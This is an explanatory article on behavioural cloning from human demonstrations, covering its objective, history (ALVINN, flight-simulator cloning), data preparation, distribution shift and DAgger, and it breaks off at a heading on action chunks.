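# Behavioural cloning from human demonstrations: repeated habits, low variety and cooperation with people

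## What behavioural cloning is and where it came from

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a machine to do a task by having it imitate recordings of people doing that task. A recording pairs each situation a person faced with the action the person took in it, and the training procedure fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. The result, called a clone, can then steer a car, move a robot arm, play a video game or answer a question by itself. Most of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down the rules of, say, good driving or invent a score for it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that showing a robot a task can be easier or safer than programming it, expressing it as a formula, or letting the robot experiment. Much of the research on behavioural cloning concerns the ways in which clones behave differently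 from the people they copy.

### The basic terms

A cook carrying plates from a stove to a dining table, with a counter in the middle of the room, illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is everything about the current moment that affects what happens next, such as where the cook stands, how full the cook's hands are and where the dog is. The cook sees only part of the state, called the *observation*. An *action* is what the cook does at that moment, such as a step to the left. A *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each state, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from stove to table, and a *rollout* is a run in which a trained policy chooses the actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the same algorithms work with observations in place of states,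 though a cloned policy may do worse because it lacks some of the information in the state.

*Supervised learning* means fitting a model to examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error instead of copying right answers. After each action, the environment returns a number called the *reward* (say, +1 for a plate that arrives and −5 for one that breaks), and the agent searches for a policy that collects a lot of it. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which an agent trains with copies of itself. For example, the same policy can control two cooks that practise together until they deliver plates quickly, possibly without ever training with a human.

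Behavioural cloning (BC) is a form of supervised learning, like training a classifier on labelled photographs of cats and dogs. The state takes the place of the photograph, the person's action takes the place of the label, and no reward is used. Unlike a mislabelled photograph, a wrong action changes what the clone encounters next, so small errors can grow over a long task.

### What the training maximises

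Suppose the recordings hold N state-action pairs. For any candidate policy one can ask how probable the recorded actions would have been if that policy had chosen them. If the pairs are independent, the answer is the product of the N separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute and has its maximum in the same place. So BC looks for the policy that maximises

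log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + … + log π(a_N|s_N).

In practice the policy is usually a neural network. The training program adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each of which raises this sum a little on a small batch of pairs. Santana observes that the independence assumption ignores the connection between one person's consecutive actions.

Now suppose the cook reaches the counter in the same state ten times, going left six times and right four times. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to "left". These ten pairs contribute 6 log p + 4 log(1 − p) to the sum. Their contribution is largest where its slope, 6/p − 4/(1 − p), is zero. This happens when 6(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the contribution is −6.73 at p = 0.6, −6.93 at p = 0.5 and −9.84 at p = 0.9. It falls without limit as p approaches 1, because a policy that always goes left gives probability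 zero to the four times the cook went right.

The best-fitting policy therefore gives 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right, rather than always choosing the better route or the more common one. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a paper on fast robot control, gives the general result that maximising the expected log-probability is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between expert and policy. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree, so an ideal clone reproduces the frequencies of human choices.

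An ideal clone needs enough recordings and a model flexible enough to represent two separate routes. It must also choose actions at random according to its predicted probabilities, because a clone that always takes the most probable action will go left every time. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the usual loss is different. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that drive among pedestrians, gives it as the squared distance between the predicted action and the human one. The best single prediction under that loss is the average of the recorded angles, which would steer the clone towards the counter. This averaging is one way clones lose human variety.

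### Two other ways to learn from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrator wants something. It infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. From the cook's trajectories it might infer that short walks are good and collisions with the dog are bad. If someone then moves the counter, the inferred reward still applies, while a cloned habit of stepping left may not. This is a harder problem than cloning, because many different rewards can explain the same walk. In its plain form the method also trains the policy to choose only the actions with the highest reward, so if one route is even slightly shorter, the policy always takes it and the 6-to-4 split disappears.

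*Adversarial imitation* uses two networks. A discriminator learns to distinguish the human's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for pairs that the discriminator scores as human. This encourages the learner to reach the states that people reach and to act as they do there. BC doesn't train the policy to reach those states, because it evaluates the policy only in states that people reached. However, the adversarial learner has to keep acting in the world or a simulator throughout training, while BC needs only the recordings.

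### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built the best-known early clone, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a person's driving. The program that drew the roads also supplied the correct turn for each image. The network took in a 30-by-32 camera image, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one signal for whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. It output a direction of travel, spread over 45 units. It drove the van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a human driver, but he expected that examples of good driving would not be enough, because the network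 would also have to learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

Two years later, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a smaller network that learned from a person's driving. Its only input was the camera image (960 numbers), which fed five hidden units and 30 output units running from sharp left to sharp right. As the person drove, the network was trained to match their current steering direction for each image. The target was a bell-shaped hill of activity centred on that direction, rather than a single active unit, so that slightly different road scenes required only slightly different outputs. After about five minutes of human driving at four miles an hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, on roads that ranged from a dirt track to a two-lane highway.

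A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back. Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for each shift.

No person steered in those 14 extra images. The driver demonstrated how to follow a road, and Pomerleau used geometry to work out how to steer back to it. This works for road-following because the right correction can be calculated. It's much less clear what the equivalent would be for the cook, or for a conversation. Engineers still use the same kind of trick where a task has some symmetry. *Ratatouille*, for example, mirrors each recorded scene about the robot's forward axis, flipping the pedestrians and the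 human driver's path together.

Pomerleau also worried that on a long straight stretch the network would train on hundreds of nearly identical images, lose what it had learned about curves, and end up always steering straight ahead. So he kept a buffer of 200 road scenes. Each new image and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 old scenes: the ten on which the network's error was lowest, which tended to be commonplace, and five chosen at random, so that the driver's momentary mistakes would not accumulate. By design, the buffer held a smaller share of easy, straight road than the drive did. The network needed this because it had only five hidden units and was updated during the drive. In theory, a perfectly flexible model trained on the whole recording at once would not need it, because examples of straight road don't conflict with examples of curves.

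### Learning to fly

The name "behavioural cloning" comes from a different line of work, around Donald Michie and Claude Sammut, which produced readable rules instead of neural networks. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes in detail its main demonstration, a 1992 experiment by Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times in a flight simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, made two turns, lined up with the runway and landed. The simulator logged about 90,000 control actions, each paired with a slightly earlier state of the aircraft because pilots take a moment to react. A program called C4.5 then built a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight. One take-off rule is, in effect, to pull back on the stick if the aircraft is moving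 and its nose is up by no more than four degrees.

The clones flew the whole plan, including the landing. The experimenters built a separate clone for each of the three pilots instead of pooling their data, because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another by pitching the nose up and down. The experimenters also pruned the decision trees as far as they could while the aircraft still flew properly, which produced what they called a "clean-up effect". The pilots' logs were full of inconsistencies and of corrections after lapses of attention. Pruning removed these, and the clones flew very smoothly. That is useful in an autopilot, but it loses some of the behaviour that matters to anyone who wants to know how a particular person flies, or to practise alongside something that flies like a person.

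Bain and Sammut acknowledged that the rule sets were large and hard to read, and that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. They attributed this brittleness to the absence of goals, because the rules linked situations directly to actions without recording what any action was for. Their alternative, GRAIL, learned two sets of rules from the same kind of log. One set described effects, such as how fast the nose rises for a given stick position. The other described goals, such as the nose angle the pilot seemed to aim for at a given height. The controller worked out the current goal, then looked up an action that would achieve it. GRAIL resembles inverse reinforcement learning in that both try to recover the person's goals.

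For take-off, GRAIL needed 65 lines of code and one recorded flight, while the older method needed 221 lines and thirty flights. For the landing stage, GRAIL needed 680 lines compared with 8,542, but it had not yet managed to land, which the older clones could do. Bain and Sammut suspected that GRAIL would also prove more robust, but said this still had to be shown.

### Where cloning is used now

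Behavioural cloning is still used in robotics and driving, and game developers use it to make characters move and react like people. Its largest use is probably in language models, where it is usually called *supervised fine-tuning*. A model that has already trained on a lot of text is trained further on example prompts with good responses. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next word or word-piece, and the objective is the same sum of log-probabilities. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the procedure as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. Developers commonly use it as a first stage before reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes this order as widespread. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026),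 for example, the first stage covers conversation, reasoning, instruction following and software engineering.

The demonstrator in such pipelines is often no longer a person. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for information and write reports, explains that collecting expert demonstrations by hand is slow and expensive, so developers have stronger models write them or train a model on its own output. A model cloned this way learns how often people make each choice only indirectly, if at all, through the model that generated the demonstrations.

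Some researchers want exactly those frequencies, mistakes included. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of inventory control, fine-tuned a small language model on human responses to stand in for a manager of limited rationality. The researchers kept the full dataset because they wanted to reproduce how the target population responds rather than to respond well. The same need arises wherever a machine has to work beside people. For example, a robot that shares a kitchen has to handle a cook who may come round either side of the counter, so a simulated cook that only ever goes left would prepare it poorly.

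Three defects keep real clones from being that faithful. They drift into situations that no demonstrator recorded, repeat their last action when a person would have done something else, and show less variety than the people they copy.

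## Turning human behaviour into training pairs

Some of these defects begin in the training data. Researchers turn recordings of people steering robots or playing games into a table with one state-action pair per row, and they leave out much of what the person was responding to. When the reason for an action is missing from its row, the training program has to treat the action as partly random.

### Recording

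In *teleoperation*, a person steers a robot while a computer saves the commands. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), an operator moved a small "leader" arm by hand while a second arm copied it, and the computer saved the joint positions, commands and two camera views 30 times a second. Games are easier to record because the program already receives every key press. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game, on a modified version that saved the screen image, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second.

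Pairing each frame with the action recorded at the same time creates a small error, because people take time to react. *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a dataset of people playing Atari games, reports a delay of 250 to 300 milliseconds. At 60 frames a second that is 15 to 18 frames, so a training pair may show a player firing at a target that has already moved. The flight-simulator experiments of 1992 paired each action with an earlier state to correct for this. *Atari-HEAD* instead paused the game at each frame until the player acted, which keeps the pairs matched but removes the time pressure of ordinary play.

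Robots add their own lag because an arm takes time to reach the commanded position. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) measures that lag on teleoperated recordings and shifts the data by the same number of steps.

### Five seconds with two cooks

Suppose two cooks, Ana and Ben, share a kitchen with the stove at the left end, the table at the right end, and a gap between them wide enough for one person. Ana has soup to take to the table and Ben has bowls to take to the stove. For a second they both hesitate. Ana then walks through while Ben stands aside, and as she puts the soup down, Ben sets off the other way. A recorder that saves one step a second produces ten rows:

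| Second | Cook | Own place | Own hands | Other's place | Other's hands | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | stove | soup | table | bowls | wait |
| 1 | Ben | table | bowls | stove | soup | wait |
| 2 | Ana | stove | soup | table | bowls | walk right |
| 2 | Ben | table | bowls | stove | soup | wait |
| 3 | Ana | gap | soup | table | bowls | walk right |
| 3 | Ben | table | bowls | gap | soup | wait |
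| 4 | Ana | table | soup | table | bowls | put down |
| 4 | Ben | table | bowls | table | soup | walk left |
| 5 | Ana | table | nothing | gap | bowls | wait |
| 5 | Ben | gap | bowls | table | nothing | walk left |

The training program receives only the last five columns. In those columns, Ana's states at seconds 1 and 2 are identical, but she waited the first time and walked the second. She was checking whether Ben would come through first, and when he stayed put she took her turn. The table doesn't record her intention or her memory of the previous second, so the best-fitting policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. A clone in Ana's place will walk immediately half the time, and one time in eight it will wait three seconds or more, even if Ben stays put the whole time.

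The program also does not record who took each action. Suppose the recordings include a third cook, Carla, who always lets the other person through first and adds two more waits in the same state. A clone trained on the pooled data waits with probability 0.75, which matches neither Ana, who waited half the time, nor Carla, who waited every time.

### Choosing the state

Researchers have to choose which variables describe the state in each training pair. In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of people carrying furniture-like objects around a simulated room. The state they used includes the player's position and angle, whether the player is holding something, the same facts about the partner, and the position, angle, size, category and shape of every object. They left out the walls and the goal when they trained on a single map, where those never change.

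Giving a clone more types of input can make it perform worse. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study behind the widely used robomimic datasets, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) added the speed of the robot's hand, or the positions and speeds of its joints, to the clones' inputs. Relative to their earlier levels, success rates fell by 49% to 88% for clones that received exact object positions, and by 2% to 29% for clones that worked from camera images. The researchers suspected that the clones were relying on details the tasks did not require.

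With images, the usual question is how much detail to throw away. Baker and colleagues shrank each Minecraft picture from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which they could still make out the menus. Even a full-size picture doesn't show where the player was looking, so *Atari-HEAD* includes eye-tracking data. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) uses the 117 hours of play in *Atari-HEAD* to estimate how much the point of gaze, the rest of the screen and earlier moments each help to predict the next action.

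Researchers can restore some of the missing memory by giving the policy a running summary of earlier steps. In a simulated task where one robot arm hands a hammer to another, Mandlekar and colleagues raised the success rate of cloning from 17% to 71% this way, using the same 200 demonstrations. When the robot had to assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it, the policy with memory succeeded less often (19%) than the one without it (29%), although memory helped a great deal on the same task when the policies worked from images.

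### Cutting up time and actions

Kang and colleagues recorded ten steps a second, so a typical 30-second game gives about 300 rows per player. Shorter steps preserve timing but add many repeated rows. In Minecraft, collecting one log means holding down the attack button for 60 steps at 20 steps a second. Recording one step a second would reduce this to three rows, but it would also miss a half-second hesitation between two cooks.

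How researchers encode an action also limits what the clone can copy. Baker and colleagues describe a case where half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. If the policy decides on each of the four keys separately, the best it can do is press each with probability 0.5. All 16 combinations are then equally likely, so the policy chooses one of the two human combinations only one time in eight and presses nothing one time in 16. In their experiments, a policy of this kind often did nothing, even though they had removed every step without an action from its training data.

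Treating every combination of keys and mouse movements as a separate action would solve this, but Minecraft has about 120 million such combinations. Baker and colleagues removed combinations that cancel out, such as forward with back, and made the size and direction of mouse movements a separate choice. That left 8,641 combinations and 121 mouse movements.

### Splitting joint play

A recording of two people becomes two trajectories, one for each person. In the table for the kitchen example, each cook appears once as the actor and once as part of the scene. Kang and colleagues turned about 1,000 joint games into 2,000 action sequences this way.

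The split doubles the data but discards the agreement between the partners. On one *Moving Out* map, some human pairs moved the small objects first, while others started with a medium-sized one, which is quicker to carry together. Kang and colleagues observed that two clones can pick different strategies, so that one goes for a medium-sized object while the other carries off a small one. Both actions are common in the human data, but they don't work well together.

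### When there is only video

Most recordings of people playing games or using computers are plain videos, with no record of which keys were pressed. Baker and colleagues inferred the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which works out each action from what happened before and after it. If Ana is at the stove in one frame and in the gap in the next, she must have walked right. Predicting that she is about to walk right is harder, because a policy sees only the earlier frames.

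They trained this model on 1,962 hours of play by the paid players. When tested on play it had not seen, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. They then gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet and kept about 70,000, removing segments with logos, a view of the player's face, or other versions of the game. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video, and they cloned a policy from those labels. They estimated that about $2,000 worth of labelled play from the paid players would have been enough for most of their results.

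The clone learned to chop down trees and make crafting tables, which players need for most later tools. It made an average of 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training by reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. During cloning, its predictions for the internet videos kept improving, but its predictions for the paid players began to get worse after seven passes through the data. Baker and colleagues thought the two groups might play differently or their videos might look different.

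Labels inferred from video can also miss actions, because a cook who tries and fails to enter a blocked gap may look just like one who is waiting. Later projects have still extended the approach well beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trained one inverse dynamics model for many desktop games, and *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks, drags and typing from screen recordings. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) also lists uses in driving and robotics.

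The largest example is Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, from February 2026, which used 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings to label 11 million hours of video. Policies trained on the inferred labels did better on mouse tasks than policies trained on the human-recorded labels, but they improved more slowly on typing, which the company attributes to errors in the labels.

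### Removing rows in which nothing happens

In the Minecraft recordings, 35% of all steps had no key press or mouse movement, because the player was waiting, thinking or away from the computer. Early clones did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues tried removing all of these steps, only runs of three or more, and only runs of 21 or more. All three filters generally helped the clone make more items, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly best.

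Cowling found a similar problem with a robot arm. The demonstrations opened with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. A Diffusion Policy clone trained on these recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. When the pause was cut from the recordings, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. Cowling suggests that the clone learned to stay still because it predicts about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so in the opening frames it was trained to predict no movement at all. That can't be the full explanation, because another model in the study, π0.5, predicts about as far ahead and always started.

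Removing pauses is riskier when people work together. Ben lets Ana through the gap by waiting three times in a row. If a filter deletes these waits, the clone has no example of what to do when someone else approaches the gap, and it may walk into Ana.

Researchers also filter by quality. Kang and colleagues discarded games in which the players did very badly, so their clones will underrepresent the worst human play.

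### Holding data out

To check a clone, researchers set aside some recordings and test its predictions on them. Picking individual frames at random would make the test too easy, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. *AGIL* (2018), a study of people playing Atari games, therefore kept each game entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

Even so, the same person may appear on both sides of the split. Kang and colleagues instead split their data by participant, trained a clone on each half, and had the two clones play together. Pairs of Diffusion Policy clones trained on different halves completed about a fifth less of the task than pairs trained on the same half. Splitting data this way requires a record of who was playing.

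A clone can predict held-out recordings well and still behave badly when run. Mandlekar and colleagues saved many versions of each clone during training and ran them all. The version that best predicted the held-out recordings could succeed far less often than the most successful version, so they called for better ways to choose a clone without running it.

### Who gives the demonstrations

Mandlekar and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator with 300 by six operators of mixed skill. On a task of fitting a square nut on to a rod, clones without memory succeeded 79% of the time when trained on the single operator's demonstrations and 53% when trained on the mixed group's. Adding memory narrowed the gap, raising the rates to 84% and 78%.

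The mixed group consisted of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators, with 50 demonstrations each. Plain clones of the experienced pair succeeded 59% of the time on the same task. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations lowered that rate to 47%, but raised the rate for clones with memory from 66% to 73%. Clumsy demonstrations can therefore be useful, depending on the model. These figures measure how often the clone finishes the task, so a clone that reproduced a beginner's fumbling would score badly, even though it might be what someone needs to simulate a beginner.

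People also differ in ways that have little to do with skill. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) found that each operator brought two robot arms together in a characteristic area while splitting an egg, and that this area shifted when the same operator worked in a different room. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that differences in speed between demonstrators can make learning harder, and that evening out the speeds improved the robots' performance considerably. The paper notes that this adjustment would not suit tasks where speed matters, such as table tennis.

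Recruiting more people helps increase variety. Kang and colleagues compared games by 36 students with games by four experts and by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. One of their measures, *dynamic time warping*, lines up two paths that may run at different speeds and adds up the remaining distance between them. The average distance was 7.0 for the students, 4.6 for the experts and 4.4 for the trained agent. The students also spread out more over the map. Because the experts were both fewer and more practised, the comparison does not separate the effect of numbers from that of skill.

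### How many demonstrations

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of one task, in which a robot arm puts a green ball in a basket and ignores two red ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no earlier robot training. SmolVLA and the much larger π0.5 had already learned from other robots' data. All four predict a short block of future actions at a time. The table gives successes out of the number of trials, with the opening pauses removed for Diffusion Policy only:

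| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Earlier training gave π0.5 a large advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations. By 100 demonstrations that advantage had gone, and ACT led from then on, but by a margin small enough to be chance. SmolVLA did worse after 50 demonstrations because the arm more often failed to start. When it did start, it succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials with 50 or more demonstrations.

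The levelling-off is hard to interpret because Cowling kept the length of training fixed. Each frame appeared in training about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12, so the larger datasets may simply have needed longer training. The method of retraining also mattered. The π0.5 figures come from retraining the whole part of the model that produces actions. When Cowling adjusted only a small set of added weights, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. One operator recorded every demonstration, so the results don't show how many a clone would need to learn the habits of a group of people.

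## How small errors grow over a long task

A clone learns from the states that people reached, but during a rollout its own actions help determine which states come next. After a mistake, it may reach a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call the difference between the states in the training data and the states the clone encounters *distribution shift*.

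*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from Super Mario Bros., a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against one. More recordings didn't help, because the planner never got stuck and so never showed how to get free. ALVINN's shifted camera images were an early way to supply such examples.

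### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, and that in the states the demonstrator reaches, the clone chooses a different action with average probability ε per step. The argument then takes four steps:

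1. Until its first mistake, the clone does what the demonstrator would have done, so it meets the demonstrator's states and the error rate ε applies.
2. The probability of at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the error probabilities at the T steps, which is Tε.
3. After a mistake, the clone may be in states where ε says nothing about its behaviour. At worst every remaining step costs 1, so the mistake costs at most T.
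4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

If a mistake instead affected only the step where it happened, the expected extra cost would be at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. Doubling the task length raises them to 40 and 0.2.

The figure of 10 is an upper bound. Even if every step after the first mistake goes wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9, because the first mistake often comes late. The number of mistakes can still grow quadratically with the length of the task. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. With ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, nearly four times as many.

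Many mistakes are easier to correct than this. Ross and colleagues use u for the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately. A cook who steps the wrong way might lose two steps, so u = 2, while a cook who drops the soup may have ruined the whole task. Suppose the clone acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator finishes the job. Letting the clone act for one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability of a mistake on that step. Over all T steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most uTε, or 0.2 for the cook with u = 2.

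In this second limit, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches. Ordinary cloning neither measures nor reduces that rate.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that trains the clone on its own states. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. Choose how often the demonstrator will be in control during this round. In the simplest version, the demonstrator acts throughout the first round and never again.
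3. Run the task, with the demonstrator and the current clone sharing control in that proportion, and record the states.
4. Ask the demonstrator what to do in every recorded state, including those the clone reached.
5. Add these state-action pairs to the dataset, keeping all the earlier ones.
6. Train a new clone on the whole dataset, then return to line 2 until N rounds are complete.
7. Keep the clone that performs best in validation.

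In the simplest version, the first round is ordinary behavioural cloning. If the clone gets stuck against an obstacle, the next round's data will include that position and the demonstrator's actions for getting out of it.

After roughly uT rounds, at least one of the clones is guaranteed to have an expected cost no higher than the demonstrator's plus uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. If no available policy can match the demonstrator in all those states, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network generally doesn't have this shape. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires many more rounds.

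The test of DAgger with a human demonstrator used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The clone was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from a shrunken picture of the screen. Each lap supplied about 1,000 training pairs. An ordinary clone fell off just as often no matter how many laps the person drove, because the laps were alike. DAgger's clone almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

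DAgger requires a lot of work from the human driver, who has to supply about 20,000 steering directions over 20 rounds, most of them while the clone controls the kart. People normally steer by watching the effect of their last action, but here their directions have no effect until the next round of training. The clone also has to make mistakes while driving, which is acceptable in a racing game but could be dangerous in a car.

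### Interventions and noise

A less demanding arrangement lets the clone act while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The person's corrections become new training pairs. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) also used the person's choice not to take over as evidence that the robot's behaviour was good enough.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used corrections of this kind on robots at the company Physical Intelligence. They note that taking over is disruptive and that even expert operators do it with uneven quality. They add that corrections can teach a robot to avoid or recover from large mistakes but do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

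The person can also stay in control while a computer disturbs their actions. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random noise to the demonstrator's commands, so the demonstrator had to keep recovering from small errors. They adjusted the amount of noise to resemble the trained clone's errors. DART performed an average of 62% better than ordinary cloning when people taught a robot to grasp objects in clutter. On a simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the demonstrator.

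Noise makes the recordings less natural, which matters if the goal is to copy a person rather than finish a task. For example, a cook whose arm keeps jerking will probably walk more cautiously than usual.

### When a longer task need not be harder

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how many demonstrations a clone needs, and found that this number can be the same for long and short tasks.

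Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the log-probability objective described earlier, often called *log loss*. In the four-step argument above, we added up T separate error rates to get the probability of a mistake anywhere in the task. They bounded this probability directly, by treating each complete trajectory as one example. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given state, the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The probability is the same whether the clone or the demonstrator is in control, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from the demonstrator's states to the clone's without an extra factor of T.

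If the total reward for the task lies between 0 and R, the clone's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that the training program can choose from. For example, with 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.085R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the limit grows in proportion to T, but still not to T².

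This result assumes that one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters throughout the task, as a neural network normally does. If it had separate parameters for every step, it would have much more to learn in a longer task, and DAgger could still have an advantage. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general, although they can in particular cases. The kart experiment may be an exception, since a linear rule applied to a tiny picture probably couldn't match a human driver.

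People don't always act the same way in the same state, which weakens the result. When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the shortfall can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. If every step also carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² in the worst case, even for methods that keep consulting the demonstrator.

Foster and colleagues also tested log-loss cloning on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. They scaled the rewards so that tasks of different lengths were comparable. The clones did no worse on longer tasks, and in the Atari game they did slightly better.

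### When actions are continuous

A clone can match a person exactly when it chooses between "left" and "right", but when it chooses a steering angle, it will almost always be off by some small amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in a simple version of this problem, enough examples can make the error arbitrarily small, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. If every mismatch counts as an error, ε = 1 and the quadratic bound becomes T², which is useless because the total loss over the task can't exceed T.

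For continuous actions, it makes more sense to measure the size of each error and check whether later actions shrink or enlarge it. A one-dimensional example shows how a clone can enlarge its own errors. Let x be the clone's distance from the demonstrator's path and u its correction (unrelated to the recovery cost above). Suppose the next distance is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, depending on how the machine works. The demonstrator never leaves the path, so we can't tell from the recordings which formula is right.

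The correction u = −1.5x removes the error immediately under the first formula. Under the second, it turns an error of x into −3x, so the error triples in size at every step, and an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 2 after seven steps. No fixed multiple of x works under both formulas, and any smooth policy behaves roughly like a fixed multiple when x is small.

This machine is unstable, since its errors grow even if the clone does nothing. For unstable systems with enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid errors that grow like 2^T in the worst case. They show that errors can also grow exponentially in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves and the demonstrator also corrects them. In the stable problems they constructed, the error of any smooth policy, with or without a fixed amount of random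 noise, grows at least like 1.05^T until it reaches a ceiling, which is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The clone has to copy the demonstrator's responses, and in these problems any smooth policy that does so destabilises one of two systems that look identical in the recordings.

In a simulation of such a problem, the clone's error during rollouts rose as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. The system damped the effects of purely random actions, so they did better than every trained policy. Mandlekar and colleagues saw a milder mismatch between held-out error and rollout performance in their robot clones.

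More complicated policies can avoid the problem. In the one-dimensional example, a clone that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x removes the error within two steps under either formula. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help, because they show how the demonstrator responds away from the usual path.

### Action chunks

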